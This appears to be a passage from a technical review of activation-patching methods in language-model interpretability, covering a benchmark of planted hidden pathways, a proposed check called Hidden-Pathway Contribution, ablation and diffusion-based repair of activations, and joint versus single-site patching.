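a(x) = ReLU(u · x̃ − b)

where u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is the highest value that u · x̃ reaches on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore exactly zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x̃ past the threshold switches the unit on. Going one natural standard deviation past it typically changes the logit difference by about 3.

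Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions in which x̃ varies a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by overshooting a natural change. The other half read directions in which x̃ hardly varies, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. The four families of pathway differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural when the pathway is on |
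|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly towards one of the answers, or towards a random word | New units are active that were always zero |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron with a strong effect on the answer | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | Into 64 such neurons | Those neurons leave their natural ranges |
| In-range | Into 128 neurons, each clipped to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

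Liu and Chen then applied seven equally large groups of interventions to each modified model. One group used whole-state patching, and two used mean-difference patching, at strengths of up to 3 and up to 5. The other four used versions of DAS:

- DAS trained on the unmodified model, with the size of its patch multiplied by 0.2 to 4.
- The same kind of direction, turned by up to 85 degrees towards a random natural direction.
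- DAS trained on the model that contains the planted pathways.
- Restricted DAS, also trained with the pathways present, which may not use the 32 directions of greatest variance at the site or the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model.

Restricted DAS is designed to test for right answers reached by the wrong mechanism. If the directions it excludes hold all of the information about the answer, any success must come from somewhere else.

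The true label comes from running each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the source's answer only when the pathways are on. A second label, pathway-dominated, applies to any intervention in which the pathways supply more than half of the final logit difference, whether or not the answer changed. A configuration is one combination of model, task, site, family and random seed, usually with 1,500 interventions on prompts not used in training. The 928 configurations included 1,405,500 interventions in total.

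### Why a wrong-mechanism success can look more natural

Among interventions that gave the expected answer, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual were poor at detecting those that used the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, both had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family. These scores are below chance (0.5), so successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. The same was true of verb agreement in GPT-2 and Qwen. In the two Pythia models, the scores on that task were between 0.47 and 0.62, the highest either measure reached anywhere. Reversing the ranking would therefore improve detection in some models but have no effect or make it worse in others.

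Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. In an invented example, an intervention moves the state by m units and the logit difference starts at −3. The natural mechanism adds 1 for each unit, and a planted pathway adds 3(m − 1) once m exceeds 1. The logit difference then reaches zero at m = 1.5, compared with m = 3 under the natural mechanism alone.

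| Distance moved | Logit difference with the pathway | Without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | Failure |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Wrong-mechanism success |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | Success by either route |

The answer changes at m = 1.5 with the pathway and at m = 3 without it. Every wrong-mechanism success therefore has m between 1.5 and 3, and every success that would also occur without the pathway has m above 3. If m is also the distance from natural states, the AUROC among successes is exactly 0.

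Distance appears to work much better when the test includes failed interventions. In the same example, the pathway-dominated interventions are those with m above 1.5, so distance identifies them perfectly. In the real benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions. A researcher who tested a distance measure on this easier problem might then rely on it to interpret a patch that worked, which is the problem that matters.

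The rule in the software library *reward-lens* has this difficulty. When a patched state is far from natural ones, the rule labels the patch pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small. A successful patch usually has a large effect, so for successes the rule is effectively a threshold on Mahalanobis distance. Among successes in the planted models, that distance had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and family. Liu and Chen didn't test the cosines and norm ratios that Kumaran and colleagues report, but those also describe only the patched state.

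Liu and Chen first tested Algorithm 1 on a small synthetic classifier, where it did well. They set each check's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless null-space cases, while Algorithm 1 flagged only 4%. In the language models, however, Algorithm 1's AUROC among successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 and was below chance for most of the in-range pathways.

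### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a check called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which examines what happens after the intervention. It requires natural prompts for each answer but no labels for the interventions.

1. Run the natural prompts and record the range of every feed-forward neuron at the last token in the layers above the site, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
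2. Run the intervention and note the logit difference, LD, and the answer it implies.
3. Run it again, but clamp each of those neurons to its range for that answer. Work upwards layer by layer, so that later layers receive inputs that earlier clamping has already changed. Call the new logit difference LD′.
4. Divide the loss by the typical natural margin:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD′)) / median |LD(x)|

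The median is over the natural prompts x. An HPC of 1 means that activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the decision as a typical natural prompt does in total. If the divergence lies in directions that don't affect later layers, no neuron changes and the score is zero.

Liu and Chen tested four variants. The strict version clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer. The loose version clamps all of them, as in the steps above. The other two project each layer's activity onto natural activity before clamping. One uses a single flat subspace for each answer, and the other uses a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural examples.

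The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks. Each value is an AUROC for finding wrong-mechanism successes among successes, averaged over configurations.

| Family | Local-PCA residual | Algorithm 1 | Strict HPC | Loose HPC | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
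| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.64–0.86 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.23–0.59 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Loose HPC scores between 0.82 and 1.00 on the three families in which single units leave their natural range. For the silent family, this result is close to circular because the planted units are always zero on natural prompts. Clamping therefore switches them off, which is almost the same operation that defines the true label. Liu and Chen acknowledge this and treat that family as a sanity check. The hijack and distributed families are somewhat harder because the pathway acts through neurons that the model also uses naturally, but they too produce the kind of activity that HPC removes.

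The clamping step matters as well as the later location. Liu and Chen also measured how far later feed-forward activity was from natural activity, without clamping. This distance scored between 0.57 and 0.94 among successes in the same three families. Unusual activity often accompanies a success without contributing to it, and only the second run shows how much the decision depends on that activity.

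### When every neuron stays in its range

Loose HPC mostly fails on the in-range family, the test that matters most. It scores 0.94 on verb agreement in GPT-2, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the other cases. If 128 neurons each move to the top of their usual range, each adds only a little to the answer, but together they may add more than any natural input would. Clamping each neuron to its own range does not prevent this.

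The theorem about patch-closed sets explains why the gap is so large. If a check only tests whether each neuron is within its own range, any state inside a box with sides parallel to the axes will pass. Natural activity usually fills only part of that box, and subspace patches can reach the rest by combining values that never occur together.

Projecting onto natural activity should remove such combinations, and it often helps. With the local projection, HPC reaches 0.83 to 0.85 on in-range pathways in Pythia-1.4B, 0.73 to 0.75 in Pythia-6.9B, and 0.85 on verb agreement in Qwen. On the pronoun task, it reaches only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. No check was reliably better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen, but only 6 of the 24 configurations there had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

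The averages for the easier families also deserve some caution. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, loose HPC scored 0.83 to 0.87 when Liu and Chen averaged across configurations, but 0.68 to 0.77 when they ranked the interventions within each configuration and then pooled them. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, loose HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and Algorithm 1's fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The broad ordering is more stable. In the three larger models, loose HPC beat the local-PCA residual by at least 0.26 for every random seed, task and family with visible units.

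Part of the remaining error may come from the formula, because HPC measures how much of the margin disappears, not whether the answer changes. In the invented example, the typical natural margin is 3. Clamping the pathway reduces the margin of the patch with m = 2 by 3, which gives an HPC of 1 and reverses the answer. It reduces the margin of the patch with m = 4 by 9, which gives an HPC of 3 but leaves the answer unchanged, so the genuine success gets the higher score. Dividing each loss by the patched run's own margin would give 3/2 = 1.5 and 9/10 = 0.9, and that ratio exceeds 1 exactly when clamping reverses the answer.

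### Trained interventions seek out the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also used the benchmark to test DAS when a hidden pathway is available. They trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways and measured what share of its successes were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
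| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, almost all successes went through pathways that no benchmark prompt activates. The DAS loss does not discourage this. The problem was largely absent in GPT-2 on verb agreement, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong. DAS therefore seems to use whichever pathway is easier, and the planted pathways were designed to be easy.

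DAS can use the planted pathways without training on them. Directions from the unmodified Pythia models switched on the planted units when applied at up to 4 times their normal size, and 39% to 63% of the resulting pronoun successes were pathway-dominated.

Restricted DAS allows a controlled measurement of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with the same three families, restricted DAS still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases, and every success was pathway-dominated. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded in 14% to 18% of cases, and at least 92% of the successes were pathway-dominated. A researcher who looked only at IIA would have concluded that the pronoun's gender was also present in directions that had little to do with the model's own mechanism.

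In the Pythia models, between half and four fifths of restricted DAS's successes on verb agreement did not depend mainly on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the natural signal extends beyond the 32 directions they excluded. Success in a restricted subspace therefore doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway either.

These results also show that a hidden pathway can be as consistent as a natural mechanism across the prompts a researcher thinks to test. In GPT-2, DAS trained with visible pathways gave the expected pronoun in 87% to 91% of cases on prompts it had not seen in training, and nearly all of those successes went through the planted pathways. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* argues that an effect produced by a hidden pathway would appear in one configuration and disappear or reverse arbitrarily in others. Testing for this is sensible, but a consistent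 effect does not rule out a hidden pathway.

### Penalising unnatural activity during training

Instead of checking a direction after training, a researcher can try to keep DAS away from hidden pathways in the first place. Liu and Chen added a penalty to the DAS loss:

loss = −log p(c) + λ · (average relative distance of later feed-forward activity from natural activity)

Natural activity here means the flat subspace fitted to natural runs that give the intended answer, and λ was 5. The penalty applies to layers above the site, not to the patched state itself. They tested it only in GPT-2, at one site. The results for the pronoun task, without and with the penalty, were:

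| Family | DAS: success rate | DAS: pathway-dominated share | Restricted DAS: success rate | Restricted DAS: pathway-dominated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98% → 87% | 98.5% → 4.5% | 52.5% → 41% | 100% → 100% |
| Hijack | 94% → 88% | 100% → 4.7% | 66% → 17% | 100% → 100% |
| Distributed | 96% → 89% | 100% → 4.5% | 34.5% → 30% | 100% → 92.3% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty almost eliminated the problem but lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The model evidently had a natural mechanism that DAS could use, but without the penalty, DAS used the planted route because it was easier.

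The penalty made restricted DAS succeed less often but hardly changed which pathways its successes used. Because restricted DAS couldn't use the natural directions, the planted pathways were still its main way to lower the loss, and a penalty of this size didn't outweigh the reward for the right answer. On verb agreement, penalised restricted DAS almost never succeeded, which is the desired outcome. Liu and Chen advise against trusting results from a restricted subspace, even with the penalty.

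The experiment also favoured the penalty, which measures later activity after the planted units have added their output and so captures everything the pathway changes in those neurons. In this setting, DAS never relied mainly on the in-range pathways even without the penalty, so the penalty had nothing to correct, and its effect on the hardest family remains unknown.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

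Liu and Chen ran the same kinds of intervention on the original four models to look for hidden pathways that training itself had produced. For every model except Pythia-1.4B, they also included the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They counted a success as suspicious if its loose HPC was above 1.

For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching, DAS and DAS mixed with random directions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. The highest rate was for DAS on the pronoun task in GPT-2, and most of the others were zero. A small comparison found no suspicious successes out of 591 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and one out of 599 in its instruction-tuned version.

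Restricted DAS is more likely to reveal a hidden pathway, but it rarely succeeds when 32 directions are off limits. Liu and Chen therefore also excluded only the single direction of greatest variance, along with the direction that ordinary DAS had found:

| Model | Task | Success rate | Successes | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronouns | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
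| Pythia-6.9B | Names | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronouns | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times with no suspicious cases. Liu and Chen think the natural signal extends over more directions than they excluded. Wu and colleagues had also found information spread across several attention heads in GPT-2.

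Qwen was the exception, with about 30% of its restricted successes on verb agreement suspicious, whether one direction or four were excluded. All the suspicious cases occurred at the last token in layer 20, and their highest HPC was about 6. None was suspicious under strict HPC, so these interventions pushed ordinary neurons beyond their usual range rather than activating silent ones. At the same site, ordinary DAS produced only 2 suspicious cases in 808 successes, and whole-state and mean-difference patching produced none.

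Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism here. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, which makes the estimated loss inaccurate. Another reason for caution is that these interventions had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site. As in the invented example, a patch with a large margin can lose more than a natural prompt's entire margin and still give the same answer. Restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of its attempts on verb agreement, so the candidates make up about 2% of all attempts.

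To find out what the check would miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to successes that used the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways. If natural hidden pathways resemble these, they account for at most about 1% of successes in an unmodified model, where the check flagged 0.8%.

For in-range pathways, the threshold caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes and often none. On verb agreement in GPT-2, loose HPC ranked these cases well, but the threshold caught only 1.5% of them because almost all their scores were below 1. So even when the threshold flags no cases, almost any number of successes could still depend on unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

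The check also examined only every second layer above the site in the two largest models. It clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or other token positions. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore don't contradict Tanyel and Ayvaz, because the off-route effects they report in unmodified models run mostly through attention.

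## Can interventions be kept natural without losing what they test?

Since no check reliably detects afterwards that an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism, researchers could try to avoid unnatural states in the first place. Liu and Chen's penalty discourages unnatural activity in later layers. Other methods act on the patched state itself, but each keeps only some aspects of it natural. These methods can also interfere with experiments that depend on combinations of values that real inputs rarely or never produce.

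### Choosing a replacement value

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued that the claim being tested should determine what value replaces an ablated component's output. If the claim is that the network never uses the output, any value should do, even an enormous one. But researchers usually mean that the output carries no relevant information about the current input. Redwood Research tests this with resample ablation, which draws replacements from the same distribution as the component's normal outputs, so only their connection to the current input is lost. Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution.

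Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first input number is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component C doesn't matter. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 both times, so A's output from one run should be able to replace its output from the other. C's output can come from any run. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes random swaps wherever the hypothesis allows them, and measures how much worse the network performs, with a large drop in performance being evidence against the hypothesis.

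This guarantees that every copied value has occurred on a real input, but not that the combination has. One scrubbed run can mix activations from many inputs, and Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that create divergence on purpose. Causal scrubbing limits the mixing by requiring all the supposedly unimportant inputs to a component to come from the same random run. This rule matters in the earlier example, where the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ and h₁ and h₂ are always equal. If the state is (1, 1, 1, 1), copying both h₁ and h₂ from a run where they equal 3 leaves the output at 1, but copying only h₁ raises it to 3.

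Natural values can also be misleading. If resampling puts a singular subject's activation into a plural sentence, the later layers receive perfectly ordinary information that happens to be wrong. Optimal ablation, the method that Li and Janson use to gauge spoofing, avoids much of this by searching for the least harmful constant:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

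Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. The search uses gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than a\*, the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the expected loss of a\*.

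The guarantee is about damage, so a\* can still be unnatural. Suppose a component outputs −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, the two are equally common, and the output adds to the logit difference. If L is the squared error, the best constant is 0, which the component never outputs.

In practice, optimal ablation still agreed well with counterfactual ablation, which is designed to keep the state consistent by taking the replacement from a prompt that differs only in its names. When Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by importance with each method, the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

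McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) used resampling to study self-repair. Li and Janson found smaller circuits with lower loss when they used optimal ablation than when they used earlier ablation methods.

### Training a patch towards a natural target

Ablation only removes information, whereas a DAS patch is supposed to give a variable a new value. Grant and colleagues therefore add a second goal to DAS, the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in 2025. For each patch, the researcher works out which values the hypothesis's variables should have afterwards, takes m natural states that have those values, and averages them:

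h_CL = (1/m)(h(x₁) + … + h(x_m))

The loss compares the patched state ĥ with this target:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ·h_CL)/(‖ĥ‖‖h_CL‖)

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards similarity in direction. The total training loss is L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets the weight given to naturalness.

The three-number network of Makelov and colleagues shows why a specific target is useful. Its natural states have the form (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. If the patch is meant to change x from 1 to 5, the target is (5, 0, 5).

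| Direction | Patched state | Output | Distance to the natural line | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

DAS can't distinguish between these directions because all three give the right output. Distance to the natural line ranks the supposedly illusory first direction ahead of h₃. Distance to the target ranks it last and ranks the third direction first, which here copies the whole natural change. More generally, the loss penalises any movement along a dormant direction, because the target never moves along one. But if a tiny movement is enough to trigger a hidden pathway, the penalty will also be tiny.

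The target is an average of natural states, and the network may respond to that average differently than to the states themselves, as the earlier ReLU network does. The method also requires real inputs with the intended combination of values. If "this" always goes with a singular noun, no natural target exists for a patch that combines "this" with a plural noun.

Grant and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. The task involved continuous values, so the original dataset rarely contained a state with exactly the values needed, and they had to generate an input for each patch. With small values of ε, IIA stayed the same or rose slightly, while the earth mover's distance (EMD) between patched and natural states fell. DAS could therefore reach the same accuracy with less divergence. The fall in EMD is expected, since the loss rewards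 it directly.

They then tried a version that compares only the subspaces DAS assigns to the hypothesis's variables, and trained it without rewarding the right output. For this very small test, they generated vectors with 18 coordinates, two of which determined the class while the other 16 were noise. The ten classes lay on a two-by-five grid, with correlated noise around each point. A network with one hidden layer learned to classify the vectors, and DAS then had to swap one of the two meaningful coordinates.

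| Training loss | EMD along the two meaningful coordinates | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Right output only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The divergence fell by more than three quarters, but IIA was already almost perfect.

To see whether lower divergence has any practical benefit, Grant and colleagues split the classes into a dense and a sparse group of four, leaving out the other two. They trained an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. The latent loss transferred better than the usual DAS loss. Across 30 trainings (two groups, five random seeds and three losses), divergence in training predicted accuracy in the new group with an R² of 0.73:

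IIA in the new group ≈ 0.989 − 0.34 × EMD in training

The link is strong, but the effect is small. On the regression line, a difference in EMD of 0.025, as in the first experiment, corresponds to less than one percentage point of IIA. The deviations from the line were also far from normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 10.7 (a normal distribution has 3), so a few training runs may have had a large influence on the result. Changing the loss also affects things other than divergence, so the regression can't show that divergence caused the worse transfer.

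The experiment also contained no planted hidden pathway, so it doesn't test the main worry. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The latent loss also doesn't guarantee anything about an individual patch, because it only penalizes the average.

### Learning what natural states look like

The latent loss needs a separate target for each patch. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead model the natural distribution of activations, with no hypothesis about which variables matter. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to turn noise into realistic activations.

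1. Take a natural state z₀, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and a vector ε of random noise.
2. Mix them as z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t chosen at random between 0 and 1.
3. Train the diffusion model to predict ε − z₀ from z_t and t.

As the share of noise grows, the mixture moves in the direction ε − z₀. Following the predicted direction backwards in small steps turns pure noise into a new state.

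Luo and colleagues trained each diffusion model on one billion states from the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, as it read web text. To repair a steered state, they mix the rescaled state with noise in equal parts (t = 0.5), then remove the noise in 20 steps back to t = 0. Starting with more noise gives the diffusion model more freedom to change the state.

They compared generated states with real ones using the Fréchet distance, where lower is better. The last column is the distance between two samples of real states.

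| Llama model | Generated states | Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | Real states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.53 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |

The generated states are closer to real states than the reconstructions are, but still more than twice as far from them as real states are from one another. The distance measure compares only means and covariances. Finlayson and colleagues found that networks respond abnormally to synthetic states that match real ones in both, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a natural response.

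The repair loses some information even when the activations don't need repairing. When Luo and colleagues applied it to ordinary activations in the 8-billion-parameter base model, the model's loss on text rose by 0.051, much less than the 0.198 rise with a sparse autoencoder.

The repair improved steering. Luo and colleagues tested it on 500 random autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment, using a language model to grade the text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. At a given level of fluency, text generated from repaired states generally expressed the concept more strongly. If the repair had only weakened the steering, the trade-off between fluency and concept strength would have stayed the same.

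Steering quality also improved as the diffusion models' loss fell. Each 60-fold increase in training compute halved the gap between that loss and its estimated minimum. These results concern the text a model writes, and none tests whether a repaired intervention uses the network's normal mechanism.

### Steering along a curve

When a concept varies along a known scale, a researcher can fit a curve to the natural states and move the model's state along it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the model's internal states traced a curve.

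Suppose the mean is 300 and the researcher wants the model to predict numbers around 500. Mean-difference patching at half strength, using the average states for 300 and 700, moves the predicted mean to 500. It also makes the predictions much more spread out, because the straight line between those two states leaves the curve they lie on. When Sarfati and colleagues moved along a smooth curve fitted through the average states for each mean, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

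They also trained linear classifiers to read the mean from the state and steered along the classifiers' directions. Steering along a single direction again moved the state away from the natural ones. Turning gradually from one classifier's direction to the next kept the spread stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The curve keeps the steered state near the average states the researcher fitted it to, so steering along it can't overshoot as a large multiplier does. But in the last layer, where Sarfati and colleagues compared the two paths, a state close to the natural states for 500 has to give similar predictions, so the curve's success is less informative about mechanism than it may seem. The method also requires a continuous scale and enough examples along it. Sarfati and colleagues point out that such scales are harder to identify in ordinary language than in lists of numbers.

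### When projection replaces the intervention

A repaired state may look natural because the repair has undone the change the researcher wanted to test. We can see when this happens by applying the diffusion method to a single coordinate. Suppose its natural values, −1 for plural and +1 for singular, are equally common, and the diffusion model is perfect. Mixing a value x equally with noise ε gives ½x + ½ε, which is positive whenever ε exceeds −x. By symmetry, the model turns positive mixtures into +1 and negative ones into −1.

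| Value before projection | Chance of +1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0 | 50% |

A state pushed to 3 almost always comes back as 1, which removes the overshoot and preserves the meaning. A state pushed only to 0.5 becomes plural almost a third of the time, and even an ordinary singular state becomes plural 16% of the time. Real networks probably spread such information over many coordinates, which makes these errors much rarer. With 16 coordinates all carrying the same value, an ordinary state would change about three times in 100,000. Less noise would also preserve more of the intervention, but would leave more of the unnatural part in place.

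Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their repair loses information, partly because the diffusion model receives the state only after the noise has been added. They suggest also giving the model the clean state.

Projection is most harmful when the experiment depends on the unnatural combination. In the earlier example, the unnatural state (3, 1) distinguished three networks that behave identically whenever h₁ and h₂ are equal, as they are on every real input. Projection moves this state to the nearest natural one, (2, 2), where all three networks output 2, so the experiment can no longer tell them apart.

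A researcher who projects a patched state should therefore measure it again before interpreting the output. The variable the patch was meant to change should have its new value, and the other variables should be unchanged. If the projection has changed another variable, the output reflects a different intervention from the one in the hypothesis.

### Interactions that single-site patching can miss

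Whole-state patching at one site avoids many of these problems because the state at that site comes from a real run. But patching one component at a time limits what we can learn from an experiment. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which explanations fit all the states an experiment reaches.

In their basic case, component A feeds component B, and a single number summarises each one's output. Suppose both numbers are 0 in the clean run and B copies A, so b = a. Two explanations of the logit difference y are

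y = a + b

y = a + b + a(b − a)

| What the researcher patches | a | b | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, letting B recompute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| A, with B held at its clean value | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Patching A moves the state along the line b = a, and patching B moves it along the line a = 0. Kadu and colleagues call these lines arms. The extra term, a(b − a), is zero on both arms, so no number of single-site patches can distinguish the two explanations. Joint patching, which sets both outputs at once, reaches states off the arms and can distinguish the explanations.

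The same applies whenever B responds to A along a straight line, b = ma + c. If a₀ is the clean value of a, the interaction that single-site patching misses is

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

or any multiple of it. A general cubic formula in a and b has ten coefficients, and single-site patching leaves three independent combinations of them undetermined, or 30%. With five components that respond to one another along straight lines, it leaves 40 of 56 undetermined, or 71.4%. Less can hide when the connection is curved. For a normalisation step of the kind they analyse, only terms of degree 5 or higher can stay hidden, and for a simple softmax no polynomial term can.

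Joint patching conflicts directly with naturalness because it deliberately makes A and B inconsistent. When a researcher patches only A, the network computes B's output itself, so B is consistent with A. The jointly patched pair may still be natural, because B also takes input from other parts of the network and some other prompt could produce a = 2 with b = 3. But a rule that allowed only the value B computes from A would exclude the test that separates the two explanations.

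In trained networks, B doesn't follow a perfect line, so single-site patching can detect the interaction a little. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs with GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each using two attention outputs from different layers. They estimated the formula for the interaction from the internal states alone and calculated its mean square over the states each method reached. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching in 171 of the 185 runs. In 180 runs, joint patching had a greater advantage for the estimated formula than for 95% of random formulas.

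These figures describe how visible the interaction would be if it existed, and don't show whether the network contains it. They come from a later analysis of data that Kadu and colleagues had already inspected, and many runs share prompts and tasks.

Unnatural values can also distort such comparisons. In an earlier version, the single-site patches went up to 50% beyond the states from other prompts, while the joint patches stayed within them. In 105 runs, joint patching appeared to test at least one interaction less well than single-site patching. When both methods used the same range of strengths, this happened in only 9 runs. Polynomial terms grow quickly at extreme values, so an experiment can look more informative just because it pushes the network further.

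### Testing whether an effect carries over

An explanation of a circuit often combines effects measured one component at a time. This assumes that B's effect stays the same when A changes. Kadu and colleagues test the assumption with four runs:

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y is the logit difference, u and v are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 in place of u or v means the component keeps its clean output. T is zero if the two effects add up. In the invented example, T is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 under the first explanation and 7 − (−2) − 3 + 0 = 6 under the second.

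They applied this to the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. A was one of the heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers, and B was a name mover. They took the root mean square of T over 256 combinations of replacement outputs in each of 31 runs. In the median run, it was 0.0071 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, but the largest deviation in a run was typically 17.4%.

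A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits that Kadu and colleagues had preregistered. They still call the result exploratory because they had also planned a comparison with heads outside the circuit, and most of those heads had interactions too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error.

The effects therefore nearly add up in this circuit, but only the runs that set or held both outputs could show this. A cubic formula fitted to the single-site data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for a guess of zero. Because the test fixes the name mover's output, it also leaves out the earlier heads' main role in the published circuit, which is to change what the name mover attends to.

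### Stating and certifying the set of interventions

If a question requires states that may be unnatural, the researcher can at least specify which interventions a score covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the score as an average over two stated distributions:

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1.

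One experiment shows how much Π can matter. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and made a simpler version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of those 256 values between two images and checked whether the original network and the simpler version gave the same answer. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, about 26 changed per test, and the answers matched 98.4% of the time. At 50%, about 128 changed, and agreement fell to 55.9%. The networks were the same in both cases, so whether the simpler version counts as faithful depends on the swaps used to test it.

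Asiaee also attaches a margin of error that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever they stop. The simplest version gives a margin after n tests of

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. After 5,000 tests, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points. A second version narrows faster when the results vary little. At the 10% swap rate, it needed 93 tests to certify that agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,219 for the simple version.

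The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they sample from a distribution q, they multiply each result by Π(I)/q(I), so that the average still estimates the score under Π. They can then look for contexts where a patch fails, without biasing the reported score.

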